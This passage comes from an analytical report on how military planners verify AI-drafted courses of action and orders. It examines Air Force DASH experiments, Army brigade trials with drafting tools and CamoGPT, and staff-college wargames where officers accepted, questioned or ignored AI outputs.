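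Even a viable course of action is far from a finished plan. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the ABMS team's model of battle management, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

### Who decided that a plan was viable?

No public account names the judges. Henley mentions an "assessment team" for DASH-1. For DASH-2, the Department of War reports that the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork. Grading the plans was a separate job, though the same people may have done both. For DASH-3, Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. No one has reported whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine; the assessors at GIDE 9 did not know.

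The standard is equally unclear. "Viable and tactically valid" could mean that a plan is physically possible, with enough fuel for the aircraft and a weapon that can reach the target, or that an experienced officer would be willing to carry it out. An officer might reject a physically possible plan because it sends a scarce intelligence aircraft too close to enemy missiles. The tools took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, so the judges may have looked at the same things, but the Air Force has not published their criteria.

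The choice of standard could have affected the software's and the operators' scores differently. If the judges checked plans against the briefing package, they gave an advantage to software that had processed the whole package. Under that standard, an operator who remembered a missile's real range and used it instead of the approximate one in the spreadsheet could have lost marks.

The ABMS team also had a stake in the outcome, since it promoted the model of 52 decisions, led the experiments that tested it and announced the results. This is common in early development, and nothing suggests that anyone manipulated the figures. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, told DefenseScoop "We're not professional scientists", but said they were trying to use the scientific method. It is to the team's credit that Ohlund listed the weaknesses of his own headline result. A technical report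 would be more reassuring, but none appears to be public for any DASH. It would need to include the number of problems, the number of options from each tool, the grading rules, and how often two judges agreed. Without it, readers can't tell whether 97% means 32 options out of 33 or 970 out of 1,000.

### What the operators did with the drafts

Operators who had the tools must have chosen some options, changed others and ignored the rest. Each choice was a small act of review, which the organisers may well have recorded. The final demonstrations in DASH-2 compared crews with and without software on speed, quantity and quality. As at GIDE 9, judging the operators' contribution would mean comparing the options they chose with those the tool offered.

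Even that comparison could mislead. Suppose 70% of a tool's options were valid, and 90% of the options crews chose were valid. The crews might have rejected the invalid ones, or they might have taken whatever the tool ranked highest. To tell which happened, the organisers would also need to know what share of the top-ranked options were valid.

The participants have talked mostly about trust. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen arrived at DASH-3 sceptical but came to trust the software more because some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. An officer who treats a draft as 80% finished is likely to keep working on it, but growing trust can also lead people to check less. The published accounts do not show whether that happened here.

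### How long would a full check take?

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Of those 300, 90 would be invalid if 70% were valid, and nine if 97% were. At one minute per solution, a reviewer would need five hours to check the solutions for one problem and 100 hours to check everything one tool produced in that hour.

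These numbers are only an illustration. The 70% may come from a different company's tool, the 97% comes from a different task, and one minute is a guess that might be too short for looking up a sensor and the weather. But a more accurate tool doesn't make a complete check any shorter, because someone who wants to find all nine bad options still has to look at all 300.

In practice nobody would check them all, but the tools ranked their options, so an operator could look at the first few. At twenty problems an hour, the operator would have three minutes for each, enough to check three options at a minute apiece. If the ranking were unrelated to validity and the errors were independent, all three would be valid 34% of the time with the 70% tool and 91% of the time with the 97% tool. A good ranking should improve on these figures, but a ranking could also do worse, because a fault can make a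 plan look attractive. For example, a plan that leaves out a necessary tanker aircraft looks quicker and cheaper than one that includes it.

Errors from one tool are also unlikely to be independent. If a single correction would have raised validity from about 70% to more than 90%, then one fault caused roughly two-thirds or more of the bad options. A reviewer who recognises the fault can reject every option that shares it, which cuts the work from hours to minutes. One who misses it will see that the top three options agree and may well be reassured.

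Ohlund expects software to take over more of the sorting. He described to SIGNAL Media a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, in which the computer makes, prioritises and sequences all the recommendations and the person makes some final decisions. This would solve the problem of volume, but the operator would never see most of the options. If the software wrongly ranked a good plan low, that plan would be lost without anyone having rejected it.

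### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. One company's software recommended actions against a target, another's matched weapons to those actions, and a third's built the courses of action. Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each tool is right 90% of the time, and no tool corrects the one before it, the final plan is right about 73% of the time.

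The operators had a more explicit reviewing role than before. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes them as expert evaluators whose job was to stress-test the software's logic and report its limitations to the programmers sitting behind them. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, saw a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of the courses of action in the second week. This suggests the operators found real faults and the programmers fixed them, although the crews had also had a week's practice. The Air Force published no figures for quality. It is also easier to find faults in a tool over two weeks, with its programmers in the room, than to spot a single bad plan during an operation.

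Captain Adam Sochia's team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and with the software it completed five or six in the same time. That left roughly ten minutes per tasking, including any checking, which is enough to look carefully at a few options but not nearly enough for hundreds. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was still going on and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

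Another DASH followed in July 2026. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the laboratory's software assessed each run as it happened, with and without the companies' tools, and showed the operators and companies measurements of how the process had gone. This is a clear improvement on waiting for an analysis afterwards, but the article doesn't give the share of options that were valid or the number of bad ones that operators rejected.

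Ohlund wants future experiments to use complex, ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would resemble real staff work more closely than choosing a weapon for a target does. They would also be harder to grade, because experienced officers could reasonably disagree about whether a plan is viable. The percentage of plans judged viable would then depend heavily on which officers the Air Force asked.

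## What did Army staffs find when they checked AI drafts in training?

Assessors produced the Air Force's percentages by grading plans made by crews and software. Two Army brigades have published accounts by officers who took part in the planning. These accounts give no percentages, but they describe in more detail what goes wrong in an AI draft. One, an infantry brigade, used AI for much of its written planning during a training rotation in April 2026. The other, an artillery brigade, compared a chatbot's plans for artillery strikes with its own officers' plans in May 2025.

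### From a spoken plan to a written order

The infantry unit was the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, which trained at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk. Visiting brigades there face a resident opposing force nicknamed Geronimo. *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026) describes how the brigade produced its orders.

The brigade used an AI tool to extract the tasks and deadlines, and sent its battalions a warning order within an hour of receiving the division's order. A second tool sorted the material for mission analysis, so the operations officer went into the briefing with a structured draft instead of a folder of marked-up notes. Officers still had to decide which tasks were essential, whether the assumptions held and how much risk the plan carried.

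The lead planner for one defensive operation gave the spoken walkthrough in the twelfth hour of planning. Wearing a headset and standing between a whiteboard and a map, the planner described the operation in sequence, including the terrain, routes, firing positions and what the brigade would do if events did not go as planned. The intelligence and fire support officers interrupted to add details from their own fields. The walkthrough took twenty minutes, and the formatted draft was ready thirty minutes later.

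Each of the brigade's three orders took roughly 23 hours, which left about ten hours once the staff had this draft. In that time they had to complete the annexes, make revisions, get the commander's approval and do all the checking. The captains do not say how the staff divided those hours. They say the pace was much faster than most brigades manage in such a rotation, but give no figure for other brigades.

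Drafting from speech creates an unusual problem for the reviewer because the transcript itself can be wrong. If the planner names the wrong road, or the software mishears a battalion's number, the draft can match the transcript perfectly and still be wrong, so the reviewer has to check the map or ask the planner. The captains like the method because it preserves what the planner said, which a tired note-taker might garble. That seems right, but it also preserves the planner's slips of the tongue.

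*3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) transcribes a press briefing in which the brigade's commander, Colonel Richard Bell, said a warning order took under half an hour to produce. The captains' figure was an hour. Bell and the captains may have been describing different orders, or may have measured from different start and end points. A ten-minute check would be a large part of such a short process, so it would be useful to know whether either figure includes one.

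The staff spent some of the time saved on war-gaming, which took a little over four hours on average. War-gaming can catch some errors. Officers who play through a battle and track its timing will often notice that a battalion cannot reach its position in time. But they play the plan on the map and in their heads, so the war game will not reveal a different departure time in the written order.

The brigade also finished its defensive order 72 hours early. According to Bell, brigades at Fort Polk usually publish theirs about when Geronimo sends out its scouts, so the battalions have to rush. This time they could plan properly, put in all their obstacles, rehearse, and then add more obstacles. The defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots.

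A defence can hold despite errors in the order, so this result is weak evidence of the draft's quality. But issuing the order early probably helps with checking, because the battalions can review it too. A battalion with three days to rehearse has time to discover that a position is in the wrong place and ask the brigade about it.

### What the officers kept for themselves

The officers developed the courses of action by hand. They also did not use AI for the commander's intent (a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended result), or to choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders.

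The captains and their commander give different reasons for this. The captains object mainly on principle, because they see these decisions as the ones the Army commissions officers to make. Bell agreed about the commander's intent, but on courses of action he gave a practical reason, that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Better models could resolve that practical objection, but not the captains' objection on principle.

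The title of Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) is stronger than the evidence supports. The lead planner did not ask the AI for courses of action, so the staff had no AI-generated ones to judge during the rotation. The brigade did use AI in most other steps of its planning. It may have tested AI-generated courses of action during the year it spent building its tools and been disappointed, but neither Bell nor the captains describe such a test.

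Others in the Army had already reached Bell's view. In October 2025, Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* reported that language models could not yet reason about spatial relationships or follow a developing situation well enough to produce a plan a soldier could act on. These are practitioners' opinions of the tools they had then, and newer models may do better.

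The staff did use AI to question the courses of action that officers had developed. Before a meeting to coordinate the plan, the brigade's executive officer used a tool to generate difficult questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. This use needs much less checking than drafting does, because a poor question wastes a minute of the meeting but isn't sent to a battalion as an instruction.

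Bell told reporters that he had put AI on the staffs because the brigade could control it there, according to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026). Each staff section had built its own bot by giving a language model the relevant doctrine and the brigade's formats. The intelligence section's work must have strained the brigade's control, because its bot processed more than 25,000 reports from drone sensors in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds around the clock.

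Nobody could have read all the reports as they came in. An officer could check the accuracy of a few statements in the bot's summary by tracing them back to the original reports, but this would not show whether the summary had left out an important report. Bell did not describe how the section checked the bot's work.

### The errors that the section chiefs caught

The captains saw four kinds of error in the drafts: incorrect unit designations, inverted phase lines, invented control measures and wrong timings. They warn that any one of these could lead to friendly fire, a missed link-up or a breakdown in timing if it reached a subordinate unit. They do not explain which error would cause which outcome, or how the section chiefs found each one, but readers can infer much of this.

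One wrong digit in a unit designation can assign a task to the wrong battalion. The brigade's battalions include 3-187 Infantry (the 3rd Battalion of the 187th Infantry Regiment), where the first number identifies the battalion. If that number is wrong, two battalions might go to one place and none to another. Worse, the headquarters might believe that none of its own troops were on a piece of ground and approve fire on it. Reviewers can catch a battalion from outside the brigade by comparing the draft with the list of units under the brigade's command. If the draft has swapped two of the brigade's own battalions, the list won't reveal the error, and reviewers have to compare each task with the plan.

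A phase line is a line on the map, often along a road or river, that units use to coordinate their movement. The captains do not define "inverted", but presumably the draft put the lines in the wrong order. For example, a company might be ordered to fall back across a river and then behind a road before artillery fires on the ground between them. If the draft reverses the names of the lines, the company would stop just behind the river, in the area the artillery will hit.

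Checking each name would not catch this error, because both lines exist and belong in the order. The reviewer has to trace the movement on the map. An officer who knows the ground well might notice the error just by reading the sentence, but it would look normal to anyone else.

Some drafts contained plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order. Control measures are the lines, areas and points that a headquarters marks on the map to direct its units, such as boundaries, checkpoints and assembly areas. A company told to meet another at an invented checkpoint may radio back to ask where it is, or it may pick the nearest place with a similar name and miss the link-up.

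This is probably the easiest of the four errors to find by comparing, because the reviewer only has to look up each name. A simple program could do most of this checking, but it would also flag the control measures that the brigade had added on purpose, so somebody would still have to review the results.

Timings were off by 30 to 60 minutes, which is enough for a battalion to arrive after its supporting fire has ended. To find these errors, an officer has to recompute the timings using a realistic speed. During the rotation, one battalion moved more than 17 km around Geronimo without being detected. Moving 17 km takes eight and a half hours at 2 km/h and about 57 minutes less at 2.25 km/h. Two careful officers who disagreed slightly about how fast loaded soldiers move through woods and swamp could therefore differ by as much as the errors in the captains' list. They would probably disagree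 much less about the speed of a vehicle convoy on a good road.

All four errors are visible in the draft, and none is an omission, such as a task in the division's order that is missing from the brigade's. The tools may have left nothing out, but omissions are also harder to notice. A reviewer who checks only what is in the draft won't find a missing task. To find one, the reviewer has to check each task in the division's order against the draft, and a staff that has just used AI to avoid reading that order line by line may be reluctant to do this.

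This also bears on the captains' claim that the tool extracted tasks with fewer errors than people scanning by hand. The claim may well be true, since people skip things when they are tired. But to establish it, someone would have needed to compare the tool's results and the people's with a complete, independently made list of the tasks.

The people who have to carry out an order can find some errors most easily. In the procedure taught in Marine Corps University's *7-40 Crosswalk*, confirmation briefs follow reconciliation and the crosswalk. In these briefs, subordinate commanders explain how they understand their part. A battalion commander who traces a route on the map in front of the brigade commander has a good chance of exposing an inverted phase line. The captains do not say whether any of the four errors were found this way.

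### What nobody counted

The captains write that the section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat the AI's output as validated. The captains credit training and discipline rather than luck. This explanation is plausible, but it covers only the errors that somebody caught, and the share of errors caught can't be calculated without knowing how many were missed.

Suppose the section chiefs found 12 errors across the three orders. That would be a catch rate of 92% if the drafts contained 13 errors, but only 30% if they contained 40, and 28 errors would have gone out to the battalions. The captains could have written the same article in either case, because they would have seen the same 12 errors. They do not report how many errors the chiefs caught, so a reader cannot tell whether inverted phase lines turned up once in the rotation or in every draft.

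The time officers spent on review is also missing. If ten section chiefs each spent half an hour checking an order, the review took five hours of work, and the AI almost certainly saved labour overall. If they each spent four hours, it took 40, and the saving might have disappeared. The order could still have come out sooner, because ten people can check at once while a first draft used to depend on one or two, but the brigade would have gained that speed by using its officers' time.

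The third gap concerns errors found only after the brigade published its orders. A correction from the brigade or a call from a puzzled battalion would have been evidence that the section chiefs had missed something. Neither the captains nor Bell mention any such corrections or calls. There may have been none, or nobody may have kept track. In a 70-minute briefing, Bell did not bring up errors in the AI's drafts, and the reporters did not ask about them. The battalion staffs who worked from the orders would be the best witnesses, but no public account appears to include them.

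The setting probably made checking easier in some ways and harder in others. The tools ran on an unclassified network with a good connection, which the captains do not expect in a war. But the command posts in the field moved every 18 to 30 hours, so the staff checked drafts under something like the pressure of a real campaign. That pressure makes the list of errors more convincing than one from an office would be, and it is also a reason to doubt that the section chiefs caught everything.

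### Named validators and version control

The captains want a brigade to have a single source of truth, a version control process, and named validators for each class of product before it adopts AI. They argue in the Modern War Institute article that a brigade using AI without these is worse off than one that does not use AI. They do not say how fully their own brigade had them in place during the rotation.

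A named validator is a specific officer who must approve a certain kind of document before it goes out. The engineer officer might validate the obstacle plan, and the intelligence officer the description of the enemy. This prevents a familiar failure in which five people look over an order and each assumes someone else has checked the times. It also ensures that the person checking knows the subject.

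Having each section validate its own part of the order works least well for material that several sections share. For example, the artillery may use a phase line as the signal to stop firing while the infantry uses it as the place to halt. Each validator could find their own section's paragraph correct even though the two paragraphs disagree, so somebody also has to validate the order as a whole. Validators also need to be told how to check. A conscientious officer who isn't told to recompute the travel times might just read the timeline twice and sign it.

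Version control means keeping track of which draft is current and what changed since the last one. Staffs have always needed this, but AI makes it more urgent. The captains observe that every refinement of a plan forces changes in the timelines, tasks and tables, and they used AI to handle this work. If the tool rewrites a whole table because one route has changed, it may also alter an entry that an officer approved an hour earlier, and that approval doesn't cover the new entry. With a record of the changes, the validator can recheck only the entries that are different.

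A single source of truth is one authoritative copy of the facts that everybody uses, such as the list of phase lines or the distances along each route. It would help most with figures left over from an earlier route. But a mistake in that copy spreads to every document, and reconciling the documents will not reveal it, so the copy deserves the most careful check.

### The artillery brigade's side-by-side comparison

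Maxwell, Roger and Davis, in *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo*, describe a narrower test by the 41st Field Artillery Brigade, a Germany-based V Corps unit that Maxwell commanded. In May 2025, during a five-day training cycle in the exercise Swift Response 25, the brigade had the Army's chatbot CamoGPT produce targeting plans on the military's secret-level network and compared them with plans by its own officers. The test covered only lethal fire from the ground at ground targets.

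The planners gave CamoGPT what a targeting staff would normally use:

- a map template of where they expected the enemy to be
- a list of the targets most worth destroying
- overlays showing what surveillance would cover
- forecasts of the ammunition supply
- the plan for the movement of friendly troops

CamoGPT received some of this as typed prompts and some as structured documents. In under five minutes, it returned several courses of action. Each ranked the targets by priority, explained the sequence of strikes, noted which strikes depended on surveillance, and forecast when the guns would need more ammunition.

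That is a different kind of course of action from those the 3rd Brigade's officers drew up by hand. A targeting plan is largely ranking and scheduling, which a language model can do from lists. A plan for moving battalions across country depends much more on the map. So the two brigades' decisions, one to let AI draft courses of action and the other not to, conflict less than they first appear to.

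Maxwell and colleagues report that the comparison exposed three kinds of blind spot: gaps in surveillance, flaws in the sequence of fires, and supply thresholds that a hurried staff might overlook. They give no examples, but a plan with such problems might schedule a strike on a mobile launcher for an hour when no sensor is watching it, attack an air-defence radar after the helicopters have flown past, or use so many rockets on the first day that the brigade cannot fire its planned strikes on the third.

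The article is less clear about how many of these faults were in the officers' plans. It describes things that staffs "might otherwise overlook", which could refer to this staff or to staffs in general. Maxwell and colleagues also do not report how often CamoGPT pointed to a gap that didn't exist. Planners lose time on false alarms, and can make a sound plan worse if they believe them.

Comparing a machine draft with the staff's own plan is a promising way to check it, and in one respect better than only reading the draft. Officers who have already worked out their own plan can examine where the two differ, while officers who start from the machine's draft may never think of the alternative. This benefit depends on the officers finishing their plan first, and the article does not say whether they did. The staff also has to do all the planning it hoped to save. If both plans rely on the same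 wrong ammunition forecast, comparing them will not reveal the error.

The officers' plans were better on deception, judgement of the context and coordination with the manoeuvring troops. Maxwell and colleagues also list three limitations, and a reviewer has to handle each one differently.

CamoGPT could not analyse terrain. An option might look sensible as a list and still place a launcher in a bog, or behind a hill that blocks its fire. A reviewer needs a map and some knowledge of the weapon to find such an error. Comparing the option with its source documents would not help, because they may not mention the bog or the hill.

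It also handled poorly structured inputs badly. If someone pastes in a target list and the columns shift, a priority can end up beside the wrong target, and the resulting plan may still look tidy. A reviewer should therefore check the inputs before judging the output. The "under five minutes" figure also leaves out the time needed to put the inputs in order first and check the options afterwards.

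The third limitation was that CamoGPT could not interpret the commander's intent, which requires judgement. Suppose the commander wants to cross a river within two days, and the target list includes the only bridge because the enemy is using it. Destroying the bridge would follow the list but undermine the commander's plan. An officer who has heard the commander explain the operation would probably spot this at once, but a reviewer who has only the documents might approve the strike.

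Maxwell and colleagues call CamoGPT's options viable, but their written findings do not say who judged this or by what standard. They also do not report the number of errors or how long review took. The pilot supports the claim that CamoGPT could quickly produce options worth discussing, but it does not show whether officers given only those options would have noticed their flaws.

### The follow-up at Avenger Triad

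The brigade planned a second round for October 2025, during Avenger Triad, a V Corps command-post exercise. Under the plan, CamoGPT would cover electronic warfare, information operations and space capabilities as well as artillery, and would work with the Army's existing software for directing fires. The developers were also to prioritize shared editing, a graphical display for comparing courses of action, and version control, which the captains of the 3rd Brigade recommended the following spring.

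The artillery brigade took part in the exercise. *Avenger Triad ’25* (Sutherland, 2025) describes how V Corps coordinated air defence and artillery, and a photograph shows an officer at a meeting between the corps headquarters and elements supporting the 41st. *V Corps strengthens readiness and teamwork during Avenger Triad 25* (Johnson, 2025) reports more than 1,500 participants and dozens of simulated reports a day, which would have suited a test of how people check drafts under pressure. Neither article mentions CamoGPT or any other AI tool. Both appeared before the exercise ended on 2 November, so they could not have included final results, but no later account of a CamoGPT test there appears to be public. The brigade may have run the test and not published the results, or the test may never have happened.

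The brigade continued to use AI for targeting. *AI on the Frontline* (Blanco, 2026), a short video report, shows its soldiers in March 2026 with a system that recommends targets. The system is part of a V Corps initiative called Project Talon. According to Blanco, the training programme ensures that a soldier always makes the final decision. Blanco does not name the software, so the system may not be a continuation of the CamoGPT pilot.

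Three weeks later, in *The Brain of the Battlefield*, Blanco (2026) listed the brigade among several V Corps units applying AI to their work. In it, Major Jeffrey Wilson, an analyst on the corps staff, warns that without defined inputs, instructions and supporting data that reflect how the unit really operates, a tool's output may be inconsistent or impossible to act on. The artillery brigade had found a similar problem with its poorly structured inputs the year before. Neither of Blanco's reports gives the number of recommendations that soldiers rejected, or how many of those rejections were right.

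## When did officers at staff colleges accept, question or ignore the machine?

The two Army brigades reported which errors their officers found in AI drafts, but said little about how officers decided whether to believe a draft. Staff colleges, which teach planning to mid-career officers, have described several such decisions. Their instructors can watch a team closely for hours. At the Army War College, a team stayed with a flawed AI plan for too long. At the Army's Command and General Staff College, a staff challenged an AI result, tested it and then accepted it. At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, students used their AI tool less as planning went on.

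### Accepting a plan that ignored resources

On 18 July 2025, officers on the War College's Theater Army Staff Course played a wargame about U.S. Army Pacific, a theater army, which is the Army's headquarters for a whole region. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that one team had Donovan, the planning assistant that GIDE also paid for. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The team was working on operational design, in which planners frame the problem and sketch a broad approach before planning in detail.

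The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan, the AI tool, for a solution. Its first recommendation looked sound, but thirty minutes into play the team realised that it ignored limits on resources. One member still deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team changed its plan late and nearly lost the game as a result.

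Wilcox and Metcalf see two biases here. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or idea one meets, even when it deserves little weight. Automation bias, which controlled experiments have measured, is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. The first half-hour could be ordinary anchoring, since a team might have stuck just as long to a colonel's whiteboard sketch. The remark is better evidence of automation bias, because the speaker treated the machine's approval as a reason to keep a plan the team already knew was flawed.

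The team found the error, so this case would count as a success in a simple catch rate. The problems were that the team took half an hour to find it and that finding it did not settle the matter. Half an hour is a small delay in a plan that takes days, but the brigade at Fort Polk sent out a warning order in less time than that. A staff working at that pace would have found the error after the order had gone out.

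This evidence is weak, and Wilcox and Metcalf call it anecdotal. They do not give the size of the team, the prompt, the resource that ran short or how the others responded to the remark. They also do not report how teams without AI did in the same game, and human planners forget about resources too. In the article, they argue against handing military judgement to machines, so they had reason to remember this moment better than an uneventful one.

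The earlier experiments included a week-long game in May 2025, which the US Army War College describes on its *Issue Papers* page as the first classified wargame about war plans at this level. Wilcox and Pfaff report that in that game Donovan could not reason about geography and kept track of earlier exchanges only when users managed its memory. A tool with that memory problem could lose a limit that a user had typed an hour earlier, though nobody has said that this caused the mistake in July.

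### Questioning a result of 75%

In one wargame at the Command and General Staff College in Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, the AI was the adjudicator, deciding what happened when the two sides acted. Weist, Kepley and Musgrove describe the game in *Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal. They gave a large language model, comparable to GPT-4.1, the Army's doctrine, the operations order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities. The staff then played two courses of action, turn by turn.

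In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to fix (hold in place) an enemy force of more than five companies. In the model's result, the battalion kept 75% of its combat power and the enemy kept 40%. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model's explanation was that artillery, attack aviation and close air support (aircraft striking near friendly troops) were all fully available. The staff realised they had assumed this support would make little difference.

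They then reran the turn with weaker support.

| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The staff did well to doubt a result, ask where it came from and change the inputs to see what would happen, which is more than most published accounts describe. Weist and colleagues conclude that the test "proved that the AI's initial logic was sound", but that is a stronger conclusion than the test supports.

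The model responded sensibly to its inputs in the reruns, since less support led to heavier losses, but this does not show that 75% was realistic. If the model had overstated friendly strength by 20 points every time, the realistic figures would have been 55%, 50%, 45% and 35%, but the staff would have seen the same table and been just as reassured.

To test the level as well as the pattern, the staff needed a check from outside the model. They could have worked through the doctrinal tables by hand, or asked for an estimate from an instructor who had not seen the 75%. Weist and colleagues write that the model applied the tables correctly, but they do not describe anyone repeating the calculation. The model's explanation is no substitute for such a check, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for a wrong figure as easily as for a right one. The explanation was useful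 mainly because it contained claims the staff could check, such as whether the aircraft were available in that turn.

Weist and colleagues also give only one result for each set of inputs, although language models often answer the same question differently each time. If the unchanged turn had come out at 72% on one run and 78% on another, the five-point difference between the first two rows of the table might be due to chance. Running each version ten times would have taken little extra work and shown how much the results vary.

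The staff's own estimate is missing too. Their assumption about weak support would explain 20 of the 25 points of disagreement if they had expected 50%, but would leave 25 points unexplained if they had expected 30%. Discovering the assumption was worthwhile either way, since the staff would otherwise have carried it into the rest of the plan.

The results also depended on the prompt, which was another reason for caution. For the first course of action, the staff used a long, structured prompt that listed every friendly action by function. The results consistently favoured the friendly side, and people often had to step in to keep them realistic. For the second, the staff ran two copies of the system side by side, one with the long prompt and the other with a short prompt that gave only the main effort and the key tasks. The short prompt produced much more realistic results.

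Weist and colleagues think the detail in the long prompt restricted the model's reasoning. The prompt may also have been so full of friendly actions that it covered the enemy too little. The paper presents the 75% as an example of what the short prompt could do, so that figure probably did not come from the long one. Still, when a system has just favored the friendly side too much, another result that favors that side should have to meet a higher standard.

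The staff used two standards in the same game. They overruled the model when the long prompt made things too easy for friendly forces, but in the third turn they accepted its reasoning over human judgement. Both decisions may have been right, but the article gives no rule for deciding when to trust the model.

### Checking a turn in 90 seconds

The college held a larger AI wargame on 12 November 2025, which Williams, Joyce and colleagues describe in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal. Thirty-two officers in two groups planned a joint campaign in the Pacific, and an AI agent adjudicated. They completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI completed at most two.

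The officers had two hours of training beforehand, which covered how to overrule the agent. Captain Regina Ebell, one of the students who built the agent, had learned that "you don't just ask one question and accept the first answer" (Hauck, 2026, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*).

After each turn, the agent typically returned 800 to 1,200 words of narrative and tables. The officers then spent 60 to 90 seconds in what Williams and colleagues call a validation huddle. They corrected overly optimistic loss estimates and made the enemy deadlier when the model underestimated the size of enemy missile salvos. They also stopped supply units from moving without orders, and restored the context when the conversation exceeded the model's limit.

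In a huddle, the officers could check some of the results instead of relying only on opinion, because the exercise included tables of the probability that a missile destroys its target, from 10% to 38% depending on the type of target. But each turn contained 100 to 200 data points. If all 16 officers in a group had split these up and spent the whole huddle checking them, they would have had between 5 and 14 seconds for each. They may have read some of the output earlier in the turn, which took 15 to 25 minutes in total. Even so, officers can catch little in a huddle of that length beyond results that look wrong.

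The corrections to combat results were all to outcomes that were too favourable to the friendly side. Earlier versions of the system had the same fault, which Williams and colleagues call "Blue bias" (blue is the colour for friendly forces). Knowing about such a bias helps reviewers decide where to look first, but it could also make them more likely to miss results that are too pessimistic.

In the game's sixth turn, the agent flagged a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students planning supply had not noticed. Williams and colleagues treat this as a turning point, and it is a good example of a machine checking people. The paper does not count the students' corrections of the agent or the errors they missed, so the game shows that students overruled the agent but not how reliably they did so.

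### Ignoring the tool

A team that doesn't consult its tool misses warnings like the one about fuel. The Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in its 2024–2025 academic year and gave a few students a language model tool in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate, draws on surveys of the students and the vendor's record of how much they used the tool.

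Students used the tool most during mission analysis, when a team is still collecting facts and ideas. They used it less in the later steps, although those who kept using it reported better answers in those steps. They may have become more skilful, or students who got poor answers may have stopped, leaving only the satisfied ones to fill in the survey.

Chapa and Cantu give several reasons for the decline. Many students were keen at first but had little experience with such tools, and became frustrated when they got nothing useful from them. Students also preferred to ask each other, because in a room of officers from different fields somebody usually knows the answer, and talking to that person also helps the team agree.

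Expertise also affected how much students felt they needed the AI. In the earlier exercises, students often had jobs outside their own specialty. The final exercise had much larger staffs, so many students worked in fields they knew and felt little need to consult the AI. When they did consult it, they often found that it repeated what they already knew.

Expertise may not explain all of the decline. By the final exercise the novelty had worn off, and larger staffs gave students more colleagues to ask. The tool may also have suited mission analysis better than the later steps. Chapa and Cantu publish no figures for the number of students, the number of prompts or the size of the drop, so nobody can tell how much of the decline came from expertise.

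Ignoring a tool is different from rejecting its advice, because an officer who never opens the tool hasn't judged its output. Some of the Marine students may have shown algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms did better than people overall. But an expert who finds the output redundant and ignores it may be acting sensibly.

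Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to compare their work with AI output at fixed checkpoints, such as the comparison of courses of action. This would certainly increase the use of AI, but it is less clear that it would improve checking, because an officer can produce the required comparison without thinking hard about it.

### The keenest users may be the least able to check

One student at the Marine college, an Army artillery officer, was much keener to use the tool when an exercise put him in a supply or information job. He expected it to be better at the basics of an unfamiliar field than at the finer points of his own. That is a reasonable way to use a language model, but an artillery officer who would probably notice a wrong range for a howitzer might miss a fuel estimate based on the wrong vehicle. If other officers behave like him, those who rely on AI most will often be the least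 able to spot its errors.

Chapa and Cantu do not draw this conclusion, and they recorded how officers used AI rather than the errors they made. The best support for it comes from the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Warfare School, which teaches more junior officers. In an elective there, 23 students volunteered to build AI planning tools and 13 finished. Aich reports in *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* that students with a weaker grasp of planning often struggled to recognize bad output, especially when it was polished and tactically plausible. Stronger planners quickly found invented information, weak assumptions and conflicts with doctrine.

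Aich taught the elective and based this on observing a few volunteers, without test scores. Weak planners also differ somewhat from good planners working outside their field, but the comparison seems fair because both lack the knowledge that would make an error stand out.

The pattern may go back to the first experiments. In 2023, students at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting tried Hermes, a planning model from Scale AI, the company behind Donovan. In *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, Jensen and Tadross (2023) report that many of the students' questions concerned economics, such as trade links and China's infrastructure investments, which is outside a military planner's usual expertise. Jensen and Tadross, the latter a manager at Scale AI, warned that untrained users who relied only on the model's output risked confirmation bias, the habit of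 favouring whatever supports one's existing view. The team recorded the questions but published no count of wrong answers.

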